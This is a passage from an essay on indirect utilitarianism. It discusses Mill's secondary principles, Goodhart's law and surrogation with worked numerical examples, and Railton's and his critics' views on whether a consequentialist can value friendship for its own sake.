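Someone who keeps her promises because her judgement is unreliable, or because other people need to count on her, assumes that promise-keeping is a good rule to have. A secondary aim can fail in a single case, as promise-keeping does on Nora's Saturday, and still be the best one to have. It fails as a whole when people would do more good by following another aim they could adopt, and holding firmly to it then makes the failure worse.

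### Mill's almanac

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill answered critics who said that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an act will affect the general happiness. He replied that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn how different kinds of action tend to turn out, so a man tempted to steal does not have to begin by asking whether theft makes people unhappy. The beliefs passed down from this experience are Mill's secondary principles.

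He compared these principles to the Nautical Almanac, a British book of astronomical tables that sailors used to find their position. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors do not calculate the almanac at sea. They "go to sea with it ready calculated", and people likewise enter life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

Mill wrote that the received code of ethics has no divine right, that philosophers could easily improve on it in many subjects, and that secondary principles "admit of indefinite improvement". He held that the rule against lying has exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone who is dangerously ill, and that people should recognise these exceptions and define their limits, so as to weaken trust as little as possible. Doctors kept withholding such news for another century. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90% of doctors at a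 Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to doctors at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. By then, treatment had improved and surveys had found that most patients wanted to know.

Mill is less clear about when an individual should set a principle aside and appeal directly to utility. In *Utilitarianism* he says that this is necessary only when two secondary principles conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* reads him as also allowing it in unusual cases where keeping the principle would clearly do much less good. On this reading, people should follow a principle without question if it usually leads to the best result and they cannot reliably and easily spot the exceptions in advance. They should occasionally check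 that both conditions still hold. Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that happiness is "the justification, and ought to be the controller, of all ends", though not the only end.

The comparison with the almanac is limited because using its tables doesn't affect the moon's course, whereas people change their behaviour when someone turns a useful sign of the good into a target.

### What makes a good proxy

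In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why anyone pursuing a complex goal will need proxies. Nobody can directly observe an end such as public health, nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, and choosing consistently between options requires a scale for ranking them.

A good proxy correlates with the end, is easy to observe, is hard to satisfy without serving the end, and is easy to teach. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague chose a proxy that lacked the third quality. They paid for dead rats and then, when the corpses piled up, offered one cent per tail instead. The offer was easy to understand, the tails were easy to count, and at first a tail usually meant a dead rat. But people could also collect the bounty by cutting the tail off a living rat. Tailless rats were soon running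 about the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their worthless stock, and there were more rats than before.

People can easily overlook whether a proxy is hard to satisfy without serving the end, because past experience provides little evidence about it. Nobody in Hanoi had a reason to farm rats until the officials started paying for them. A useful test is to imagine someone who doesn't care about the end and ask how they could most easily meet the target.

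The four qualities also conflict with each other. A regular census of the rats in the sewers would have been very hard to cheat, but the officials could not have carried one out. Adding conditions to a rule closes loopholes but makes it harder to learn.

Many ordinary moral rules avoid part of the problem because they set limits instead of telling people to maximize something. Once Nora has kept her promises, the rule about promises requires nothing more, and she can turn to other things. If she aimed instead to keep as many promises as possible, she would do best to promise things she was going to do anyway.

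### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when a government tries to use it for control. People usually quote the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose Amara's vaccination programme has three teams, which work 60, 80 and 100 hours a month. In town, a team can give 10 doses an hour, but each dose does only 1 unit of good, because most children there would get vaccinated anyway. In remote villages, a team can give 4 doses an hour, but each dose does 5 units of good. Every team divides its time equally between town and villages.

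| Hours worked | Where | Doses | Good done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Half in town, half in villages | 420 | 900 |
| 80 | Half in town, half in villages | 560 | 1,200 |
| 100 | Half in town, half in villages | 700 | 1,500 |
| 100 | All in town | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first three rows, doses and good rise in proportion, so doses look like an excellent measure of good. Amara starts to reward teams for the number of doses they give. The 100-hour team then stops driving to the villages, gives 43% more doses and does a third less good. Nobody falsified any figures, but the correlation Amara relied on held only while the teams divided their time in the same way.

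John and colleagues argue that there is pressure towards this kind of failure whenever people gain or lose by how they do on the proxy and the situation is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do little for the end. Rewards then draw effort towards those ways and away from work that serves the end without raising the proxy, even if nobody intends this. The pressure grows the more people stand to gain or lose.

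Pressure on a proxy goal does not always make it fail, because other forces can counteract the pressure. A company whose internal targets drift too far from making a profit will lose money until it changes them or goes bankrupt. No financial loss forces people to revise a moral rule that has stopped serving well-being, so they have to look for the failure themselves.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a small model to examine how much damage a proxy can do. In the model, the value of a situation is its happiness, *x*, plus its beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> cannot exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so people pursue happiness alone. The table shows what happens when they start with 3 units of each.

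| | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All spare resources spent on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| First sacrifices of beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Further sacrifices | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy works well at first, which may persuade people to trust it. After the second row, each gain in happiness is outweighed by the loss of beauty. But if people had started with 2 units of each, the same policy would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth proves that pushing a proxy as far as it will go leaves things worse than at the start if two conditions hold. People must already have some of a good that the proxy leaves out, and losing all of that good must be worse than the present situation, whatever people gained in return. Most people would say this of their friendships or their health. The proof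 covers only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins.

A damaging proxy can still be worth using if the alternative is worse. The best possible total in this model is 6.64, so pursuing only happiness loses about 2.4 units. If finding out how to weigh happiness against beauty would use up more than that, people would do better to pursue happiness alone. Giving up a proxy also doesn't make judgement reliable again. As one of the commentaries published with John and colleagues' article points out, people usually defend measures by arguing that personal impressions are unjust and easy to corrupt.

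### Rewarding only what one can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why so many employers pay a fixed wage instead of paying for results. Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers will spend less time encouraging their pupils' curiosity. A strong reward for one task can draw so much effort away from the others that the employer does better with a weak reward for it, or none.

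Suppose that on a fixed salary Amara's teams would each work 80 hours, divide them equally, and do 1,200 units of good. If she paid them by the dose, each would work 100 hours, all in town, and do 1,000. The salary is better even though they would work fewer hours. John and colleagues report that later economic models keep leading to the same conclusion, that rewards should be weaker when they are tied to a measure that captures the goal imperfectly.

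Praise and guilt can distort effort in the same way as pay. If a community admires only visible generosity, its members will give more to public appeals and spend fewer evenings with a sick neighbour. Someone who feels guilty about breaking promises, but never about failing people to whom she promised nothing, is likely to neglect those people. So it matters how strongly people feel about a secondary aim relative to their other aims, as well as whether the aim is good.

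### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A team that chases doses may know that it is neglecting the villages, but people can also forget the difference between a measure and what it stands for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. A donor who wants to find the charity that does the most good might look at administrative costs because they are easy to compare. Years later she cares about low administrative costs for their own sake, and turns down a charity that spends more on its office and cures more people. Better incentives will not help her, because she has nothing to gain by cheating on her own proxy.

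Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, found in two experiments that managers were more likely to confuse a measure with the company's real objective when their pay depended on one measure than when it depended on several. According to *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, having a measure is enough to cause this confusion even when pay doesn't depend on results, and treating the measure as the goal takes less thought. This explanation fits the results of *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, in which people who showed more brain activity and took longer to answer were less prone to the confusion, though this is only a correlation.

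In such experiments, ordinary self-interest can look like confusion. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water plant and to choose among nine cheaper treatments, which might make the water worse. Half received a fixed payment and half received 20% of the savings. On average, the fixed-payment group chose option 4.56 and the bonus group chose option 6.98, which saved more money. Akinyele interprets the difference as surrogation, but the bonus group may have understood the risk to the water and still preferred the bonus.

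### The miser

Accounting researchers treat surrogation as a mistake, but indirect utilitarians seem to recommend something very similar, since Eggleston's person of conscience values honesty for its own sake. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill used the love of money to show how people come to value a means in this way. Money has no more natural appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want it for what it will buy, but some come to want it for itself and would rather have it than spend it. Mill concluded that for them money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of happiness, and that people can come to love virtue in the same way.

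Mill thought utilitarians should encourage people as strongly as possible to love virtue for its own sake. He thought they should tolerate a similar love of money, power or fame only as long as it does more good than harm, because it often makes a person harmful to others.

Suppose that Piotr starts growing vegetables to save money and continues because he has come to love gardening, even though his vegetables now cost more than those in the shops. Over the years he gains 60 units of pleasure from gardening and loses 10 units because of it. Edith starts saving for her old age and comes to love her savings. She gains 30 units of pleasure from watching them grow, but loses 80 through cold rooms and missed holidays, and her brother loses 40 because she refuses to lend him money. Piotr's new motive produces a net gain of 50 units and Edith's a net loss of 90. Neither activity still serves its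 original purpose, but Edith's new love has crowded out much more good than Piotr's.

Edith may get less pleasure from her money than the 30 units assumed. Mill inferred too quickly that if someone wants a thing for itself, it is part of her happiness. John and colleagues describe addiction as a failure of one of the brain's own proxies. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain rank what is worth pursuing, has more to do with wanting things than with enjoying them. Addictive drugs disturb this signal, so addicts want the drug more and everything else less, which ruins their health. Edith might likewise crave a larger balance without much enjoying the one she has. Mill came close to seeing this when he wrote that someone who wants a thing for itself "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by possessing it. If Edith only thinks money would make her happy, it has not become part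 of her happiness.

The love of honesty makes a person reliable, an advantage that gardening and hoarding lack. Mill thought we should cultivate the habit of doing right until it no longer depends on pleasure or pain, because other people need to be able to rely on our conduct, and so do we.

### When to revise, and who should do it

People who love a secondary aim may keep it after it has stopped serving the end, so someone has to review it. The review should happen before a decision is pressing, just as, in Mill's comparison, astronomers prepare the almanac before the ship sails. Hare later called this kind of moral reflection "critical thinking." If Nora reconsiders her rule about promises on Friday night, with the food bank on the telephone, she is in effect judging the single case, and she loses the benefits of having a rule.

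Frequent review would mislead even someone with nothing at stake, because a few cases are poor evidence. Suppose that a rule does better than its best rival 60% of the time and worse 40% of the time, always by the same amount. Someone who reviews the rule after every three uses, and drops it if it did worse in at least two of them, has a 35% chance of dropping it at each review and about a 1% chance of keeping it through ten reviews. If she instead waits for 25 uses and drops the rule if it did worse in most of them, her chance of dropping it by mistake is 15%. After 101 uses, it is about 2%.

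Waiting too long between reviews also does harm, because circumstances change. Let *R* be the loss from one review, including the time it takes and the uncertainty it causes among people who rely on the rule. Suppose the monthly loss from following an outdated rule grows by *d* units for every month since the last review. If reviews take place every *T* months, the average total loss per month is *R*/*T* + *dT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*d*). With *R* = 50 and *d* = 1, the best interval is ten months, with an average loss of 10 units a month, compared with 50.5 for monthly reviews and about 30.8 for reviews every five years. Nobody can measure *R* and *d* for a moral rule, but the formula explains why a hospital should often reconsider its rules for a new treatment, while few people need to reconsider the rule against murder.

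Targets are especially hard to revise when people try to meet them with as little effort as possible. John and colleagues describe a proxy treadmill, in which people game a measure, the authority changes it, and people game the new one. They repeat a story, probably invented, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and a single immense nail when they rewarded weight. Amara could count each village dose as three, so that an hour in the villages earned 12 points and an hour in town earned 10, but her teams would then have a reason to report suburbs as villages. Still, being willing to revise a measure can remind people that it only stands in for the goal. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes an experiment in which a flexible system of measures reduced surrogation.

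A reviewer needs evidence about the end that does not come from the proxy, since a proxy measure will nearly always improve when people pursue it hard. Neth suggests pursuing a proxy while watching whether things in general are getting better or worse, stopping if they get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This may never lead to the best outcome, but it requires only a rough sense of direction. He also considers switching continually to whichever goods matter most at the moment, but anyone who could measure all of them, and how much each mattered, would hardly need a proxy. Amara could get a rough sense of direction by sending someone to a few villages each year to count measles cases. She should not reward her teams for the result, or they would have a reason to distort that figure too.

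People should help to choose the aims they live by, because those who know why they adopted an aim are more likely to notice when the reason no longer applies. The researchers who studied pay also reported in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers who had helped select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures, although discussing the strategy did not have this effect. NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* gives companies similar advice.

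A person or institution may not be able to change a shared rule alone. When Princeton University tried to stop the rise in its grades, other universities did not follow, students began to rank it lower, and it gave up the policy. Princeton was probably right that high grades had become less informative, but a university that grades strictly when others don't puts its students at a disadvantage.

Loving a proxy goal for its own sake can also distort a review of it. If Edith adds up what her thrift has done for her, she will count the savings themselves as one of the benefits. Her brother would be quicker to notice the cold rooms, but he may be biased too, because he would like a loan.

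## Valuing a secondary aim for its own sake: friendship and love

Piotr could have gone on growing vegetables only to save money and still had the vegetables, but someone who treats friendship as a means misses out on it. Stocker makes this point about the pleasure-seeker, and it applies equally to someone who treats her friends as a means to the good of the whole world. If friendship and love are among the secondary aims that do the most good, indirect utilitarians must therefore recommend caring about friends for their own sakes. Many critics think that nobody who accepts utilitarianism can do this.

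### Two husbands and a tennis player

Peter Railton gave the best-known defence of the indirect view against these critics in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He begins with John, who seems a model husband. John notices what his wife Anne needs, goes out of his way to provide it, and feels great affection for her. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does, and that life would be awful if people did not take special care of those they love.

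Anne might be hurt to hear this, because John never says that he does it for her. Railton calls John alienated from Anne and from his own affection, because he treats both as facts to consider in an impersonal judgement about how people should behave. To show that this is not only a problem for utilitarians, Railton describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen. This answer is just as chilling as John's, even though Helen is thinking of duties rather than consequences.

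Railton looks for a solution in the paradox of hedonism and starts with a simpler case. A competitive tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays below his best. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about results. He does so, comes to love playing, and wins more. He would have dropped the new approach if his play had not improved, and he has never hidden from himself that he wants to win.

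A person who wants to be happy can treat her friendships in the same way. Railton distinguishes subjective hedonism, on which she should work out whenever possible which act will make her happiest, from objective hedonism, on which she should do whatever will in fact make her happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness. A sophisticated hedonist aims at the happiest life she can have but is not committed to thinking hedonistically. If she notices that the happiest people are loyal friends, she will try to become one. Merely seeming loyal would not help, because those people are happy as a result of being loyal.

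Her motives then meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. She does many things for her friends' sakes, without thinking of her own happiness, but she would not live as she does if she believed it was incompatible with the happiest life open to her. Railton concedes that even this much hedonism may make her less happy, because the happiest people may be those who would knowingly turn down a happier life for something else they valued. In that case she has reason to stop believing in hedonism, although it could still be the correct standard for judging her life.

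Railton thinks that the tennis player's wish to win makes his devotion to the game more vivid, but evidence from another setting suggests that such motives can compete. In a study published in 2014, Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues followed more than 10,000 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Cadets with strong motives internal to military service were more likely to become officers and stay in the army, but this advantage shrank among those who also had strong instrumental motives, such as getting a good job later. The sophisticated hedonist keeps her instrumental motive in the background, which may protect her from this effect, but the study suggests that doing so takes some skill.

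### For its own sake, but not unconditionally

Railton argues that a commitment can have a condition attached and still be a commitment to the thing itself, because "strength is not the same as structure". A person values something for its own sake if it gives her reasons to act that do not depend on some further goal, however much those reasons weigh against others. A man can love both his wife and his child for their own sakes, even though one commitment must give way if the two conflict.

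A condition for doing something is different from the purpose of doing it. Suppose a woman plays the piano every evening, but would stop if it woke the baby. The baby's sleep is a condition of her playing, not her purpose. Similarly, a person can be a friend on the condition that the friendship is compatible with some larger good, without being a friend in order to promote that good.

Ordinary affection also depends on conditions. When friends drift apart because one of them moves abroad, we don't conclude that they never cared. Railton accepts that a bond that broke at the slightest change would be infatuation, so he adds that a sensible hedonist does not keep reassessing her friendships or drop one because a better arrangement briefly appears.

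He then applies this to morality. Juan, like John, is a model husband. When a friend remarks on it, Juan says that he loves his wife Linda, and even likes her, so it means a lot to him to do things for her. The friend asks about the needier people Juan could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could if everyone were always asking who needed help most. He adds that people who try to save the world alone burn out, but admits that he can't always put his family first.

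Railton calls Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. He uses "objective consequentialism" for the criterion of rightness and "subjective consequentialism" for working out the consequences at each choice. A sophisticated consequentialist accepts the first and uses the second only where it helps. This differs from the indirect view only in that Railton counts goods such as knowledge and autonomy alongside happiness. Juan, too, meets a counterfactual condition, because he would seek a different sort of life if he did not think his own was morally defensible.

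John and Juan may do exactly the same things for their wives, and both can defend their marriages on impersonal grounds. But Juan gives this defence only when his friend asks, and he uses it to justify his way of life. He does each particular kindness for the sake of his wife, Linda. Railton doubts that Linda would be sad to overhear the defence. He also thinks that Juan benefits from being willing to question his life from outside, because people who refuse to do so cut themselves off from the rest of society.

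### Does the condition itself spoil the friendship?

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue against Railton that the damage to a consequentialist's friendships comes less from what she has in mind when she visits a friend than from the conditions on which she would begin or end the friendship. These conditions help to make a relationship the kind it is. A doctor who would stop treating patients if the work no longer paid for his opera tickets could still be an admirable doctor, but someone who put a similar condition on a friendship would not be much of a friend.

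Baker and Maguire's *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* describes Cocking and Oakley's main example. An ambitious philosopher befriends a famous professor to help his career. He comes to care about the professor and never thinks of his career when they are together, but he is disposed to give up the friendship if it stops being useful. Most people would say something is wrong here, although his day-to-day motives are those of a friend.

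The example is less damaging to Juan than it looks, because the philosopher's condition concerns his own advantage. Baker and Maguire describe an epidemiologist, in the days before long-distance communication, who might have to move overseas at short notice to fight a rare disease. She and a friend both know this, so they will not buy a house together, but they can still enjoy each other's company and help each other. It would be odd to deny that they are friends, so a moral condition can limit how far a friendship goes without making it a sham.

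Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, argues that the conflict is logical as well as psychological. A consequentialist must think of her friend, "I place a special value on you, but only as long as doing so promotes the overall good." Kapur concludes that the consequentialist is treating the friendship as a means. This does not follow, because "only as long as" expresses a condition, and the pianist's example shows that a condition need not be a purpose.

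Kapur's second point is harder to answer. She imagines a society of two hostile religious camps, in which a friendship between members of different camps provokes violence. If the violence does more harm than the friendship does good, a consequentialist in the friendship has to end it, and she can regard her loss as personal but not as moral. On Kapur's view the friendship might also have to end, but it would keep a moral claim of its own. Indirect utilitarians can answer that the friends' loss counts in the total, but they have to admit that it counts no more than the same loss to two strangers would, and that it gives the friends no special reason to resist ending the friendship.

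Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, replied to Cocking and Oakley on Railton's behalf. If a woman were disposed to end each friendship as soon as it ceased to be for the best, her friendships would indeed be alienated, and she would lose most of the good they do. A consequentialist would therefore develop a firm disposition to be a friend. The counterfactual condition applies to this disposition as a whole. She should be ready to change it if having friends at all stopped being for the best, but she need not test each friendship, let alone each act. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, reports Mason's example of Sam, who ought to give up friendship altogether because his illness makes him violent and a compulsive liar.

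Mason's reply protects even friendships that should end. Card (2004), who also defends consequentialism against Cocking and Oakley, describes a friend who is drawing me into crime and drug use. I can't help him and may well give in. On Mason's account, I should end this friendship only if I should also end all my others. Woodcock gives another example, a friend who wants help embezzling money from innocent investors.

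Suppose Nora has ten friendships, each of which does 100 units of good if her friends can count on her. She could replace two of them with volunteering that would do 150 units each. If she were disposed to make such exchanges, her friends would sense it, and each remaining friendship would do only 60 units of good. Suppose also that if she stays close to one of the other eight friends, he will draw her into a fraud that does 500 units of harm. The table compares the total good under three dispositions.

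| Nora's disposition | No dangerous friend | One dangerous friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never end a friendship | 1,000 | 500 |
| End a friendship whenever something better turns up | 780 | 720 |
| End a friendship only if it does serious harm | 1,000 | 900 |

The first column supports Mason's choice between the first two dispositions. But the third disposition does at least as well in both columns, and most people already have it. Few friends would feel less secure on learning that Nora would drop them for defrauding pensioners. Matthew Tedesco defends Mason's position by denying that such dangerous relationships are real friendships. Woodcock answers that people often get the emotional support they need from friends who lead them into wrongdoing.

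Woodcock calls the remaining difficulty a dilemma, because a consequentialist who tests her friendships too often will have no friends, but if she tests them too rarely she will do great harm out of loyalty. He thinks no formula can tell her when to reconsider, since by her own criterion almost any evening with a friend is a reason to do so. She needs a trained sense of when something is badly wrong, like a soldier who has learned to obey without question but must still recognise an order she should refuse.

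The limits of loyalty also depend on how much friendship people need to keep doing good. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, holds that consequentialism encourages its reasonable adherents to be tremendously good friends. Woodcock is less sure. He points to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, who by his co-workers' accounts has had very few close relationships, and who had campaigned for more than 50 years without burning out. One unusual man is weak evidence about other people, and Woodcock notes that Nader grew up in a stable, caring family. But people in rich countries could do so much good with the time and money they spend on friends that an indirect utilitarian cannot assume her present social life is for the best. She can defend having close friends more easily than having forty of them or buying them all Christmas presents.

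Cocking and Oakley are therefore right that some conditions would spoil a friendship, but wrong if they think every consequentialist must place such a condition on her friendships. The reply works as long as people do more good with firm friendships than without them. If that stopped being true, an indirect utilitarian would have to recommend giving up friendship, and the fact that this is unlikely would not reassure her friends.

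### Can one mind hold both views?

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and leading critic of utilitarianism, thought that no condition could solve the problem. In one of his examples, a man can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, Williams says, he has had "one thought too many".

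In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams turned this into an objection to the indirect view. Part of having a firm disposition to tell the truth is valuing truthfulness for its own sake, rather than as a means to good results. But when a utilitarian reflects on her theory, she sees truthfulness as such a means. She cannot hold one view when she theorizes and the other in the rest of her life, because she is one person with one character. Williams expected that either her reflection would weaken the disposition or she would have to stop reflecting.

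Knowing that an attitude is useful does not always weaken it. Many parents believe that natural selection gave them their love for their children because it helped spread their genes, and they love their children no less. The tennis player keeps his new attitude even though he knows why he adopted it. Railton adds that nobody can be preoccupied with the justification for what she is doing while she does it. A tightrope walker should not think about the value of concentrating while she is on the rope, but this does not mean she is deceiving herself.

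The explanation of parents' love gives them no reason to value their children differently, because they do not think that spreading genes is what really matters. Williams's worry is harder to dismiss because a utilitarian does think this about well-being. How unsettling it is depends on what she takes well-being to include. If close relationships are part of a good life, Juan can conclude on reflection that his marriage is worth having in itself, and it should trouble him only when someone else's need is greater. If only pleasure is good, he must conclude that he values Linda for her own sake when only feelings deserve to be valued that way. The problem is harder to avoid for honesty and promise-keeping than for friendship, since few utilitarians regard them as part of anyone's well-being.

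Nobody has tested whether people who accept the indirect view come to care less about their friends. Woodcock thinks that critics need evidence if they claim that nobody can hold this view and still value friends for their own sake, but also that Railton takes the difficulty too lightly. People do manage something similar when they commit themselves fully to a job they took for the salary, though for some of them the commitment fades.

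Stocker also accused modern moral theories of producing "moral schizophrenia", a split between the reasons people accept in theory and the motives on which they act. This complaint would remain even if the combination were perfectly stable. Suppose that Juan visits a friend in hospital because he is worried about him. If he accepts utilitarianism, he also believes that the visit is right because no other act would do more good, so his motive does not match his reason. Chappell (2023), in *The Alienation Objection*, compares this with someone who saves a drowning child to get into the newspapers, and so does the right thing for the wrong reason. But concern for a sick friend seems to be the best possible reason for visiting him.

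Railton's distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure shows that the split need not do harm in practice, but it does not remove the split. Juan still has to regard his best motives as useful ones that happen to lead him to the right act, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks a moral theory should explain why those motives are good.

### Caring about people, not totals

Chappell offers a different solution, the subsumption strategy, in which care for particular people is already part of caring about well-being. Overall well-being matters only because each person matters, so a desire for the general good is shorthand for a huge number of separate desires, one for each person's good. The visitor's reason for going is that the visit will cheer up his friend, which is also the reason a correct utilitarian theory would give. If he could do more good elsewhere, he would have a stronger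 reason to go there, but that reason would come from the other people he could help, not from an abstract total.

This strategy deals with the coldness of John's speech. He could truthfully say that he does things for Anne's sake, and his motive would match his theory. However, the strategy does not give Anne a special place. Suppose a visit would do Juan's friend 10 units of good and the stranger in the next bed 11. If Juan cares about each of them directly and in proportion, he will sit with the stranger.

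Baker and Maguire discuss a way to narrow this gap. People usually know better how to help their friends, so an impartial person will often have more reason to help her friends than to help strangers. But they point out that such a person weighs people's interests by how confident she is of helping them. She would help a stranger instead whenever she had slightly better evidence about what he needed, and a friend could reasonably hope for more than that.

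Chappell replies that people may be wrong to think they care too much about their friends. We attend closely to the people we know and mostly ignore everyone else, so the care we give our friends is probably nearer to what everybody deserves. An impartial person therefore need not be cold. But nobody can care about billions of strangers as much as about a friend, so even on Chappell's view people will remain partial in a way that the theory does not directly justify. Chappell accepts that hobbies and sports need Railton's approach, because their value is only instrumental and a tennis player does better not to dwell on that. Partiality needs it too, because the subsumption strategy explains why Juan should care about his friend for the friend's own sake, but only Railton's approach can explain why he may care about him more than about the man in the next bed.

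### Ideals with an authority of their own

Baker and Maguire restate the alienation objection so that it applies even if nobody feels cold or hurt. On their account, accepting a moral theory alienates a person if it inhibits her from taking part properly in some ideal, such as friendship, community or integrity. They argue that some of these ideals have authority over what we ought to do, whether or not living by them has the best results. If so, consequentialism cannot be the only basic principle in ethics.

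They are more willing than earlier critics to accept that people can keep levels of thinking apart, since we all reason differently as parents, teachers and friends. They also accept that a consequentialist can weaken Cocking and Oakley's objection by applying the test to the disposition to have friendships, or to whatever more general outlook supports that disposition, instead of to particular friendships. But each move to a more general level gives consequentialism a smaller role, until a person's commitments govern nearly all of her life and she consults the general good only about whether to be that sort of person. An indirect utilitarian can welcome this, because she never claimed that the criterion should govern everyday thinking.

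Baker and Maguire's main objection to views like Railton's is that they can separate motives from the acts they lead to. The ideal of friendship calls on a person both to feel a special concern for her friend and to act on it, and it would make little sense to accept the first demand and reject the second. But someone who evaluates everything separately by its consequences may have to do this, saying that Juan ought to have a devoted husband's motives but ought not to act on them.

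How much this proves depends on whether the ideals really have independent authority. Baker and Maguire allow that some ideals have none, since a just person may rightly be alienated from a racist society. Indirect utilitarians can ask how we can tell good ideals from bad ones without looking at their effects on people's lives. They can also explain why friendship seems to have independent authority, since anyone who felt that its demands lapsed whenever something better turned up would be a poor friend. This explanation will satisfy only those who already find utilitarianism plausible. Baker and Maguire think the burden of proof falls on the utilitarians, because we are more certain that friendship makes real demands on us than of any general theory.

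Railton illustrates the conflict with a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live in different cities and meet every other week. One week Linda sounds low, and Juan pays for an extra trip to be with her. The fare could have helped Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Juan knows this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Both his devotion and the trip fit most people's ideal of marriage. Railton says that Juan should have the character that leads him to make the trip, even though making it is wrong.

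## Right motive, wrong act: act-utilitarian answers to conflict

Even some act utilitarians are troubled by Railton's verdict that Juan should have the character that leads him to make a trip that is morally wrong. They agree that an act's own consequences make it right or wrong, but they disagree about what a person with the best character should do when that character would lead her to the wrong act, and about how other people should judge her.

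Suppose Ruth does not lie, and people have relied on her all her life because of it. Her neighbour Tom, whose wife has just died, asks Ruth whether his wife ever forgave him for an affair. His wife told only Ruth that she had not. If Ruth says yes, the answer will comfort Tom for the rest of his life, and nobody will ever find out that she lied. The truth will make him wretched, and if she refuses to answer he will guess it. Ruth has nothing to gain either way, and she knows all this.

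The table shows how much good Ruth does over her life, depending on her character and on what she tells Tom. A person who lies whenever it seems best does 100 fewer units of good elsewhere than a firmly honest person, because some of her lies are mistakes and people rely on her less. We assume for now that a firmly honest person could lie to Tom once and stay as honest as before.

| Ruth's character | What she tells Tom | Good she does over her life |
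| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmly honest | The truth | 1,000 |
| Firmly honest | A lie | 1,030 |
| Lies whenever it seems best | The truth | 900 |
| Lies whenever it seems best | A lie | 930 |

Lying to Tom is the better act, but honesty is the better character to have, and firmly honest people do not usually tell such lies.

### Smart: drop the rule when it fails

Smart thinks Ruth should lie. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), he treats moral rules as rules of thumb. An act utilitarian follows them when there is no time to think, or when thinking would do more harm than good. When he stops to think, he should choose the act that will do the most good. Smart regards it as a kind of rule worship to keep a rule that one can see is failing.

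Smart notes that a man who offers to wash the dishes because he sees that his wife is tired has not deliberated, so he uses no method of deciding. Smart thinks utilitarians have good reason to encourage such feelings in themselves. He also thinks people should sometimes distrust their own reasoning. Someone who has informally promised to take one job, and then considers a better-paid one, may underestimate the harm of breaking the promise and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job, so he may do better to keep to the accepted rule. Smart accepts this much of Moore's argument for never breaking a useful rule, but thinks Moore exaggerated how biased people are.

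Ruth isn't biased, so these cautions don't apply to her. But Smart's policy works badly for people who are biased and don't notice. The flexible person in the table drops a rule whenever she thinks it fails. She gives Tom the best answer but still does 70 units less good over her life than someone who tells him the truth. Smart could reply that Ruth should train herself to be honest by habit. But most lies take some thought, so a habit she drops whenever she stops to think would not protect her much.

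Smart is more helpful on how to judge Ruth if she tells the truth. He calls acts right or wrong according to their actual results, and uses "good" and "bad" for people and their motives. In one of his examples, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 rescues a stranger from a river, and the stranger turns out to be Hitler. The man does the wrong thing from a good motive, and Smart suggests giving him a medal to encourage other rescuers. Smart follows Sidgwick in treating praise and blame as separate acts with their own results. A blacksmith who leaves out a horseshoe nail, leading to the loss of a kingdom, acts very wrongly, but blaming him heavily might only make him nervous, so that he shoes more horses badly. Ruth's friends might likewise do well to praise her for telling the truth, even though it would be the wrong act.

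### Hare: two levels of thinking

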